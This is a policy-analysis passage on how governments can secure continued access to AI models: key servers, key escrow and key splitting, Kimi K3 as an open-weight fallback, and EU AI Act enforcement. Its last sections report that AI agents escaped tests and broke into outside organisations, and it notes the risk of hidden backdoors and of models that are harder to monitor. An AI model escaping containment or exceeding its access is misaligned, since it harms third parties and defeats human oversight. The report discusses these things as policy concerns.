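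The method also protects the customer. NVIDIA says that even the machines' operators cannot see requests to Gemini or any data a customer uses to adapt it. Enterprise AI World's *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Bring Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises* adds that the method protects the model's owner against theft and tampering. Anthropic could therefore put its weights on the same machine as a Norwegian ministry's data without either party seeing the other's secrets.

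In return, the ministry would give up some of its ability to inspect the model and influence its behaviour. It could test Claude by asking it questions, as any API customer can, but could not examine the weights or retrain the model unless Anthropic supplied a tool for that.

The protection is also weakest against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the keys the processor uses to sign attestations. With those keys, they could make an unprotected machine look like a protected one, including one with NVIDIA GPUs. Chip makers generally say their products are not designed to withstand this kind of physical attack. A government that owns the building has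 plenty of time to try one, so a developer is likely to want cameras, seals or its own staff there too.

In June 2026, NATO invited separate bids for a physically air-gapped cloud, which it associates with "maximum assurance", and for a commercial cloud isolated by confidential computing (NATO, 2026).

### Whoever runs the key server can stop the model

In the Norwegian example, Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely by telling the key server to refuse the next request for the key. How soon Claude stopped would depend on how long each key lasted. If keys expired after 24 hours, Claude would stop within a day. If the server released a key only at start-up, Claude would run until the next restart, which might be weeks away, or that same night if the power failed.

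| Who runs the key server | What happens if the United States orders Anthropic to stop |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, from California | Claude stops when the current key expires or the machine restarts |
| Anthropic's or Amazon's staff, inside the Norwegian data centre | The same, unless the staff disobey their employer |
| The Norwegian government, inside the data centre | Claude can continue on the existing machines and software |
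| Norway and a trustee, who must act together | Claude can continue if the trustee cooperates |

An air gap prevents Anthropic from sending a stop command over the internet, but somebody still has to bring keys to the site or run a key server there. If the keys expire and only the developer can issue new ones, an air-gapped model can stop working as surely as an online one.

The list of approved software matters as much as the key. When Norway's engineers install a security fix, the software's fingerprint changes, and the key server will reject the machine until someone approves the new version. Unless Norway had the right to approve fixes itself, it would have to choose between delaying a fix and losing use of the model until the new version was approved.

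### Three arrangements that people call key escrow

Governments and companies use the term "key escrow" for arrangements with quite different purposes. The term does not really fit the first row of this table, because no third party holds anything there.

| Arrangement | Who holds the key or deposit | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-held keys | The customer | Keeping the cloud provider from reading stored data |
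| Government access to messages | The government or its agents | Letting police and intelligence services read communications |
| Continuity deposit | An independent trustee | Keeping a product usable if its supplier disappears or stops |

With a customer-held key, a ministry encrypts its files and keeps the master key in its own hardware. The cloud provider must send a request to that hardware each time it needs to open a file, and the ministry can refuse. If an American court orders the provider to hand over the files, the provider can produce only encrypted text. Providers also sell "customer-managed" keys, but these often sit in the provider's own systems, where the customer controls only the settings.

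These keys protect files in storage, but an AI model cannot summarise a file it cannot read. The ministry has to release the text for processing, and the provider may then be able to see it unless confidential computing keeps it in the closed part of the machine. The provider also remains subject to American orders, so in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, Chavez (2026) considers a domestically controlled operator the strongest protection for the most sensitive work.

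In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a key escrow system that would give investigators access to encrypted telephone calls. A device called the Clipper chip would encrypt the calls, and two federal agencies would each hold half of a copy of each chip's unique key. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip's encryption while defeating the part that let investigators identify the right key. Few people bought the devices, and the government gave up on the plan within a few years.

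India had a similar dispute with Research In Motion, the Canadian company that made BlackBerry phones. In August 2010 the Indian government threatened to shut down BlackBerry services unless its security agencies could read the messages. The company put equipment in Mumbai and eventually provided access to consumer messages. It said it could not do the same for corporate email, because its business customers held the keys. By 2013 India had largely settled for access to consumer messages, while the customers' keys kept corporate email from both the company and the government.

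A continuity deposit gives nobody access to anyone's messages. Companies that depend on a small software supplier have long used escrow for its source code, in case the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. Those release conditions would have to change for a closed model's weights, because customers can lose service while the supplier is solvent. Anthropic was solvent and willing to serve its customers in June 2026, and Microsoft was in excellent financial health when it cut off Amsterdam Trade Bank.

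### Microsoft's code in Switzerland

Microsoft has made the most similar promise. On 30 April 2025 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company would store back-up copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland. If Microsoft had to suspend its European cloud services, European partners would get the legal rights to access the code and use it to keep the services running.

Smith said that if any government ordered Microsoft to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe, the company would first contest the order by every legal means, including in court. He said Microsoft would write this commitment into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. The partners and the code stored in Switzerland were for the "unlikely event" that a court required Microsoft to suspend services anyway. Smith said such arrangements were already under way with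 Bleu in France and Delos in Germany.

The code would help the operators of the French licensed clouds write their own security fixes. But a release condition that depends on a court's decision might not cover a government department's immediate order, such as Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. Microsoft would have to comply first and sue afterwards, and its customers could be offline during the case. A better condition would be an observable fact, such as 72 hours without service, whatever the reason.

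The promise is also hard for outsiders to test. Smith did not name an independent trustee, and an order to Microsoft could still cover a repository that the company controls. To run Azure, the partners would need not only the code but also build tools, data centres and engineers who know how such an enormous system fits together.

A deposit of model weights would be simpler to use in that respect, because the weights of a large model are one set of files and the program that runs them is small compared with the software for a whole cloud. A competent team with the right chips could rehearse the entire procedure.

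### Splitting the key between three parties

If a state alone held the key to a model's weights, it could use the model however it liked from the first day, which no developer is likely to accept. If only the developer held the key, the state would have no guarantee that it could keep using the model. One solution is to split the key among the developer, the state and a trustee so that any two of them can recover it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the method in 1979.

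It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while one point does not. Take a tiny example in which the key is the number 42. Arithmetic is modulo 97, which means that any result of 97 or more wraps round to start again from 0. The developer picks a random slope, here 15, and draws the line

y = 42 + 15x (mod 97).

Each party gets one point on the line.

| Party | x | Share (y) |
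|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | 42 + 15 = 57 |
| State | 2 | 42 + 30 = 72 |
| Trustee | 3 | 42 + 45 = 87 |

Suppose an export order prevents the developer from helping. The state and the trustee can still recover the key from their two shares. The line rises by 87 − 72 = 15 for each step in x, so the key, which is the line's value at x = 0, is 72 − 2 × 15 = 42. If the developer and the state work together, they find a slope of 72 − 57 = 15 and a key of 57 − 15 = 42. The developer and the trustee hold points two steps apart, so they calculate the slope as (87 − 57) / 2 = 15 and also get 42.

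One share alone reveals nothing about the key. The developer's 57 fits a key of 42 with a slope of 15, but it also fits a key of 60 with a slope of 94, because 60 + 94 = 154 and 154 − 97 = 57. Every key from 0 to 96 is equally possible. Without the wrapping, if slopes were positive, anyone who saw the 57 would know that the key could not be larger than 57. A real key for the weights would have up to 78 digits, so the parties would use a correspondingly large prime instead of 97.

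Each Clipper chip's key was also split, between two agencies, but investigators needed both halves, so either agency could have blocked them. Requiring all three shares of a weights key would likewise give the developer a veto, which the split is meant to prevent. If any two shares are enough, the developer cannot stop the model on its own, and the state still needs another holder's share to take it.

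Splitting the key under a two-of-three rule requires other safeguards. The encrypted weights must already be in Norway, because the key is useless if the file is in California. The parties should combine their shares only inside an attested machine, so that no official ever sees the whole key. The same two-of-three rule has to govern the list of approved software, or the developer could still block the model by refusing to approve a security fix. The state and the trustee should start the model together at least once a year, without the developer's help, to check that their shares work.

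### Would a release work?

American law would be most likely to forbid the escrow release at the moment it was due. Under American export rules, sending software abroad in strongly encrypted form may not count as an export, but handing over the key can require the same licence as the software itself. If Washington had just ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners, it would be very unlikely to license a release to Norway. Norway would therefore have to get a licence in advance for the whole arrangement, including the release, and the Commerce Department could still suspend or revoke that licence.

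Norway could not run the model after a cut-off without escrow. If the file and two shares were held outside the United States, it would nevertheless be physically able to, and its government would have to decide whether the service was worth breaking American law. The likely consequences, such as losing access to spare chips or to the next model, would probably deter it in a three-week dispute like that of June 2026, but it might decide differently in a war or a lasting break between allies.

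The trustee faces the same choice with less at stake. An American trustee would have to obey the order. A Swiss bank or software company with American customers might also refuse to release its share, for the reasons that led Microsoft to leave Amsterdam Trade Bank early. A public institution in a third country, with little business in the United States, would be less exposed, but Norway would then depend on that country's politics. The agreement should also let a local court order the release, because the Amsterdam judgment suggests that such an order can help a willing trustee justify releasing its share.

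A deposited model also becomes outdated. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, so a copy of Fable 5 deposited at its launch would have been two versions behind within five months. Even Los Alamos had this problem, announcing that it was running o3 about three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5. An old model can translate letters and summarise tenders for years, but it is less adequate for finding software flaws before an attacker with a newer model does. The contract would have to require a new deposit with each release, or at least limit how old the deposited version may become.

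Chips and staff take longer to arrange than keys. Business Quarter reports Amazon's estimate that an AI Factory takes three to six months to install once the data centre is ready. A state that kept the weights in a vault but owned no suitable machines could be without a model for half a year. It would be better off running a copy on site every day, backed by a split key, because its staff would already know how to run the model and would notice when something broke.

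The most serious objection in principle is safety. A copy of Fable 5 deposited at launch would have lacked the filter that Anthropic added in June. If American officials had been right about the danger, a release from escrow would have kept a flawed model in use when it most needed to be withdrawn. An agreement could require the deposit to include the filters as well as the weights, and could suspend release during a genuine safety recall. But someone would have to decide whether a recall was genuine. Allied governments had no evidence for judging that in June, so the agreement would also need to give their testers access to such evidence.

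Developers also have reason to refuse because a closed model's commercial value depends on nobody else having the weights, and a leak is permanent. If Anthropic placed copies in twenty countries, and each copy had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 18 percent. Encryption and split keys should make each leak less likely, but the TEE.fail attack suggests that a well-equipped host may be able to attack the machine itself. A developer might be more willing to deposit its previous model, which would cost it less if stolen and would still handle most routine government work.

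### What others have proposed

Several writers recommend parts of this arrangement without proposing escrow. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights of fallback models locally, with enough computing capacity to run them, because a foreign supplier can close a hosted service as easily as an API. They also want standing agreements between governments, like those for energy and defence supplies, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies. They cite a presidential memorandum of June 2026 with similar instructions for American national-security agencies, which are to use several AI suppliers and keep operational control of their own systems.

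In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht distinguishes three risks for a country that imports AI: higher prices, rationed supply and a complete cut-off. To prepare for a cut-off, he suggests high-security domestic data centres for national-security work, suitable contracts with developers, and a somewhat weaker developer in a dependable allied country as a fallback. He thinks "you can't stockpile AI capability", because running a model takes a continuous supply of computing power. Escrow would be a partial exception if the state already owned the chips, since it could keep running the stored weights for as long as the hardware lasted.

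The Trump administration has been preparing an export programme that would bundle American chips, cloud services and models for foreign buyers. Its officials call the result "sovereign AI", but Chavez points out that they have not guaranteed uninterrupted access or a right to keep operating if American policy changes. Companies that commented on the programme also raised concerns about continuity. Chavez suggests clearer terms on suspension and practical exit rights. A licence granted in advance for the release of deposited weights would be a concrete form of both, and a middle power could reasonably ask for it before buying a package.

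## Kimi K3: an open-weight model as the fallback

If a developer has published a model's weights, a state can hold them without an escrow agreement or the developer's cooperation. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far. A government that stores a copy can keep using it through a shutdown like the one in June 2026. The government would lose fairly little by switching to Kimi K3 for most office work but much more in cyber defence, and it would need chips, engineers and practice to switch at all.

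### The model and its licence

Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July as a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison (2026), *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that the model has 2.8 trillion weights and came fourth in the world on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), ranks it behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

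The licence on Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3*, allows anyone to use, copy, modify and redistribute the model for free, and no clause lets Moonshot withdraw that permission. A company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Very large commercial products must also display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to internal use, where third parties get no access to the model or its outputs.

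A finance ministry that runs Kimi K3 for its own staff therefore needs no contract with Moonshot. If it hires a commercial cloud company to run the model, that company probably needs one because, according to Interconnected, almost all cloud platforms that resell models exceed the threshold. A public chatbot is not internal use, since its answers go to citizens, but the licence does not count a finished product with a built-in model as selling access to the model.

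Moonshot gives no warranty and accepts no liability, so a state has no remedy against it if the model proves faulty.

### What a state gains by holding the weights

The clearest gain is continuity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that a developer cannot change or retire a model that others already hold. A tax office that has tuned its fraud checks to Kimi K3 can keep using that exact version for as long as its hardware works.

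Renting Kimi K3 from a cloud company does not provide this, although seven companies offered the model through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day of its release. The American data company Databricks, for example, reserves the right to suspend a customer's access to Kimi models immediately if it reasonably suspects a breach of its terms.

Holding the weights also makes inspection easier. A public laboratory can test Kimi K3 and study its internal calculations whenever it likes, whereas British testers examine closed models with the developers' consent. Because the state runs the servers, it can also log every request and answer and decide who may read the logs.

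The state can also change the model's behaviour. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes a demonstration in which engineers trained a small add-on without changing the original weights. After twelve hours on 64 chips, the model solved 23 of 30 problems from a mathematics competition, up from 13. The test cut answers off at a fixed length, so part of the gain may come from shorter solutions rather than better mathematics. A ministry could use the same method for work it can grade automatically, such as sorting tax queries into categories.

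### What the British and American testers found

On 23 July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a study of the model's hacking skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

The first test, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in part of the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack on each. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model on cyber tasks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, which lets an attacker take over the target, while the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

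In the second test, each model had ten attempts to break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once, while the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in either test.

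The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. A ministry that buys Fable 5 gets those safeguards, which block some legitimate security work, so it would lose less by switching to Kimi K3 than the scores suggest. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a route through it. One success there is not evidence that Kimi K3 could break into a well-defended ministry.

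The samples are also small. If Kimi K3 had a 7 percent chance of reaching the most severe outcome on each task, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of never reaching it in 41 tasks (0.93<sup>41</sup> ≈ 0.05). The testers call the results preliminary, and their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability is based on ExploitBench alone. Even so, the gap between Kimi K3 and the closed models is too large to be due to chance.

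Much defensive work doesn't require the skills in which Kimi K3 did worst. Woodward and Rogoyski's examples are sorting security logs, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, the platform that hosts Kimi K3's weights, used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July.

### How far open models lag

AISI also measures the gap in months by finding the earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open one. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a Claude model from February on 70 short cyber tasks and a Claude model from November 2025 on the simulated network. Based on these results and similar ones for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It had not yet made this comparison for Kimi K3.

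CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier in general capabilities when it came out in April, according to ORF Middle East. Moonshot's own figures imply a smaller gap of about three months for Kimi K3. The model card (Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*) shows it beating GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, on nearly every test. Moonshot chose the tests, so three months is probably optimistic. A reasonable estimate is that the best open models are three to eight months behind at release.

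A stored copy then falls further behind. By December 2026 Kimi K3 was nearly five months old and would have been roughly eight to thirteen months behind the newest closed models. AISI also cautions that its figures do not show whether open models will soon match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### Chips, money and users

The memory needed for the weights depends on how many bits the computer uses for each one. There are 8 bits in a byte, so at 4 bits per weight the model takes

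2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

At 8 bits per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes. Storing it at 4 bits would halve that to 1.4 terabytes, but the download is slightly larger because Moonshot keeps some parts of the model at higher precision, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. The model uses only about 104 billion weights to produce each token (a word or fragment of one), but it uses different ones each time, so the chips must hold all the weights.

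A server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips has 2.3 terabytes of memory. That holds the download and leaves about 740 gigabytes for users' requests, according to the cloud company Spheron. Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 chips to run the model efficiently. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a standard product of about that size, is a cabinet of 72 chips that draws up to 140 kilowatts (Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*). It costs $6 million to $6.5 million, according to an unnamed source quoted by Tom's Hardware. Such prices are uncertain, since the same source put the cabinet's predecessor at $2.8 million to $3.4 million, while NVIDIA has used a figure of $5 million.

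LMSYS measured how many users such chips can serve by replaying real coding-agent sessions, which are unusually demanding. Eight GB300 chips handled 48 sessions at once and produced 541 tokens a second in total, or about 11 per session. If performance scales in proportion to the number of chips, a 72-chip cabinet could handle 432 sessions at once.

If one official in ten is using the model at the busiest moment, one cabinet would serve about 4,300 officials, at a hardware cost of roughly $1,400 to $1,500 per official. A government with 100,000 officials would need 24 cabinets, for about $144 million to $156 million, which is within the range that Woodward and Rogoyski estimated for a national facility. The same hardware might serve more people, because short requests put less load on the chips than coding does. But the total leaves out the building, the engineers and any spare machines. Officials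 would also find 11 tokens a second slow, because Kimi K3 reasons at length before it answers.

### Beijing, Washington and the next release

Leicht doubts that Chinese companies will keep publishing their best models once other countries depend on them. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the Chinese government could restrict future releases, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. There was no sign of such restrictions in July, when the Beijing Municipal Government publicised Kimi K3 on its website.

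Moonshot's need for revenue may be a more immediate threat. Kimi K3's requirement for a separate agreement is new, as the licence for the earlier K2 asked large businesses only to display the model's name. In August the company was seeking a share of American cloud companies' revenue from Kimi K3, according to Outlook Business. If publishing weights does not pay, Moonshot could keep its next model closed.

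The United States could also make Chinese models harder to obtain. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a dispute that began in July after reports that the US government was considering restricting Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July the Little Tech Association wrote to the government on behalf of 179 founders and companies. It accepted stricter rules for services that a company in a hostile country runs or controls, but not for published weights that an American company runs on its own machines. Two days later a group including Microsoft, NVIDIA and Meta argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite in Washington that week.

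Those who want restrictions have a serious safety argument, because a developer cannot recall a dangerous model after publishing it. But an American ban would not remove the copies that attackers already had. The companies on both sides also have commercial interests, because NVIDIA sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while OpenAI and Anthropic compete with free models.

A ban that applied to American companies would not by itself stop a ministry in Chile from running a copy it already had. It could remove Kimi K3 from Hugging Face and American clouds, so a state that had not yet downloaded it might have trouble getting a trustworthy copy. ORF Middle East expects Washington to go further and scrutinize countries that adopt Chinese models as it did buyers of Huawei's telecoms equipment. A state that depends on American chips would have to take that seriously. It might keep Kimi K3 in storage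 for emergencies and use less contentious models every day.

### Removable safeguards and unknown origins

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards. This is a strong argument against Moonshot's decision to publish Kimi K3, but it matters little to whether Chile should store a copy, since attackers can get the model either way. Being able to remove the safeguards can even help a government's security team do defensive work that a closed model would refuse.

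The government can also weaken the safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that well-meaning retraining can do this, and that standard tests often miss the damage. A ministry that adapts Kimi K3 to its own documents should therefore repeat its safety tests on the adapted version.

It is harder to establish what went into the model. Moonshot published its weights and code but not its training data, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. ORF Middle East warns that open weights do not rule out bias or a hidden backdoor, which is behaviour trained into the model that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Engineers can read the code, but nobody can find a backdoor by reading 2.8 trillion weights, and a test will miss it unless it happens to include the trigger.

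A state can instead limit the damage a backdoor could do by running the model without an internet connection, giving it access only to the files it needs and requiring a person to approve important actions. These precautions would be sensible even without a backdoor, because Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous.

### When second best is enough

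*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), calls the gap between the best AI systems and open or other cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". The paper uses the term to describe whole possible futures, but the premium also varies between tasks today. The first five rows of this table use Moonshot's figures and compare Kimi K3 with the better of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The last row comes from the joint British and American assessment.

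| Task | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet work | 34.8 | 34.7 |
| Questions about office documents | 63.3 | 69.9 |
| Legal research | 44.2 | 49.5 |
| Software engineering | 67.5 | 73.0 |
| Operating a computer | 58.3 | 66.1 |
| Most severe outcome on ExploitBench | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

On questions about office documents, Kimi K3 gives about 66 more wrong answers per thousand. A ministry could cope with that for a few weeks by checking more of the work.

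Security is different, because the result depends on how good the other side's models are. Leicht's case for importing the best AI is largely about this kind of competition. He argues that companies with weaker models will lose business to foreign rivals, that AI-written legal challenges and regulatory filings could overwhelm governments, and that defenders need models as good as their attackers'. A security gap could matter on the first day, while the other two problems would probably develop over months or years.

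Leicht therefore disagrees with Woodward and Rogoyski less than it seems. Leicht objects to relying on open models as a country's main supply, but does not object to keeping a weaker model such as Mistral's as a fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise describe a domestic alternative as "a floor, not parity". Their advice is more practical for a state that needs a fallback now, since the weights are already available. The state could also switch to Leicht's option later, because the same chips could run a Mistral model.

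Both plans would work less well in the future that Winter-Levy and colleagues call "Chokepoint World", in which progress is fast and the frontier premium is large. A stored model would quickly become inadequate for more and more work. Like Leicht, they suggest that some countries seek leverage by supplying something the American AI industry needs.

### Rehearsing the switch

Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and to keep an open-weight model in reserve. For security-critical work, they recommend regularly testing the switch to a domestically hosted model. If Chile's health ministry normally used Claude, the test might go as follows.

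1. Start Kimi K3 from the stored copy with the internet disconnected. The standard instructions download files from Hugging Face, so the ministry must also have stored the code and other software the model needs.
2. Block access to Claude without warning the staff, and redirect the ministry's software to the local server. Simple applications may need only a new address and small changes, but those that use Anthropic's own tools will need more work.
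3. Restart unfinished tasks from the beginning. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3's answers can become "highly unstable" if it takes over another model's session, because it expects a record of its own earlier reasoning.
4. Give both models the same 200 old tenders, and ask staff to mark the summaries without knowing which model wrote them.
5. Add users until the answers become too slow, and decide which departments would have priority in a real shutdown.

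The ministry can try most of this before it buys any chips, as long as it uses only public documents. Two days on a rented eight-chip server would cost about $2,600 at Spheron's November 2026 price of $53.92 an hour.

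## The EU AI Act: duties on foreign model providers

A state that holds neither the weights nor the keys can still set conditions on the sale of a model. The European Union does this through the AI Act of 2024, which puts duties on developers of general-purpose models wherever they are based. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from these companies, test their models, ask them to withdraw a model and fine them. By early December, it had publicly used only its power to demand documents. The EU is still well ahead of other middle powers in regulating foreign developers, but the Act does not oblige a developer to keep serving Europe.

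### Selling in Europe is enough

The Act applies to a "provider", meaning whoever develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name, for payment or free of charge. The European Commission explains in its guidance that this holds wherever the company is established. Anthropic therefore comes under the Act when it sells Claude to a hospital in Lyon, and Moonshot AI does when it offers Kimi K3 to Europeans as a free download.

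According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules still apply when a company builds its model into its own AI system, or uses it internally for work that is essential to a service or affects people's rights in the EU. Customers who adapt a model take on the developer's duties only in exceptional cases, so a ministry that retrains Kimi K3 on its own files would not normally become a provider.

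The main exception is for models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, excludes them.

### The duties in order

Every provider must document its model, including its design, training and testing, and give the documents to the authorities on request. It must also tell companies that build on the model what the model can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

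A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before it starts selling there. The representative keeps the provider's documents for ten years and answers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. This spares the regulator from working out which company to pursue, a problem the Amsterdam judge complained about in the case against Microsoft. The requirement gives much less control over open weights. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose weights spread through copies that no representative could control.

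Open-source models are exempt from the representative and from much of the documentation, but not if they pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and the provider must notify the Commission. A common rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training data.

Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion weights for each token, so it would reach the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens (6 × 104 billion × 16 trillion ≈ 10<sup>25</sup>), an ordinary amount for a recent large model. The threshold is a tenth of the one in California's law, so a company can owe the extra duties in Europe without counting as a frontier developer in California. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or number of users.

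artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out the additional duties for these models.

- Evaluation. The provider must test the model, which includes trying to make it misbehave as an attacker would.
- Risk reduction. It must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm in the EU, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or an AI system escaping human control.
- Incident reporting. It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
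- Security. It must protect the model, and the machines that hold it, against theft and intrusion.

These phrases leave a lot open, so the European Commission had independent experts draw up a voluntary code of practice with more detail. For example, the code sets a five-day deadline for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed it. A company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies.

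The provider does most of this work itself, and the regulator reads the results. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups object that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations (summarised by Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to check, for example, how much computing power a developer used and whether its test results are right.

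### From a letter to a fine

The Commission says it prefers to start with informal technical discussions with developers and use its formal powers when those fall short. Under Article 91, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), it can demand the documents a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also ask the Commission to send such a request.

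The AI Office can evaluate the model if the answers are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the panel. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows access through an API "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and lets outside experts do the testing. The article does not mention weights. Testers with only an API can see how a model answers, but not its internal calculations. Source code would help show how the developer runs and filters the model, but not those calculations. The Commission could argue that "further appropriate technical means" include work on the weights at the developer's premises, but a developer would probably resist.

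The European Commission's *Article 93* says the Commission may request that a provider comply with its documentation duties, reduce a risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores a request can be fined. The Commission can also accept a provider's commitments and make them binding. But it cannot shut a model down itself. If Anthropic refused to withdraw a model from Europe, the model would keep running there until Anthropic agreed to withdraw it.

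The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a developer had a turnover of €20 billion:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million.

For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine of 3 percent is €600 million, or about eleven days' revenue. The alternative maximum of €15 million matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, and for a start-up that took in €50 million it would be 30 percent of turnover. Because the 3 percent is calculated on the previous year's turnover, the maximum is a smaller share of current revenue for a company that is growing quickly. If the larger developer's turnover tripled to €60 billion in the year of the decision, its maximum fine would still be €600 million, or 1 percent of current revenue.

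*Article 101* of the Act lets the European Commission fine a developer for breaking the Act's rules, withholding or misstating information, refusing access for an evaluation, or failing to take a measure the Commission has requested. A developer could therefore be fined for refusing an evaluation even if its model is safe. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

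### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic when its powers under the AI Act took effect. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that officials confirmed the talks on 31 July.

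The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, under the heading "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than the heading suggested. He had found the AI Office very cooperative until then, but it now expected companies to have checked which duties applied to them, written their documents and appointed a representative. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, among other subjects, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

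On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

In October the press learned that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The requests covered, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.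 It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

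| Power | Publicly known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Request documents and information (Article 91) | Yes, from 24 August |
| Demand access and evaluate a model (Article 92) | None |
| Request risk reduction, restriction or withdrawal (Article 93) | None |
| Fine a provider (Article 101) | None |

Four months is a short time for a regulator that must hear the company before deciding on a fine. Staffing may be a bigger constraint, since The Next Web counted 36 people in the responsible unit at the start of August.

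### Does the Act cover a model that escapes a test?

The summer's incidents happened during testing, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents them as a test of whether the Act covers such cases. According to MLex (2026), the Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, but not testing in the real world. The drafters did not address what happens when a model gets out of a supposedly closed test and attacks a real company.

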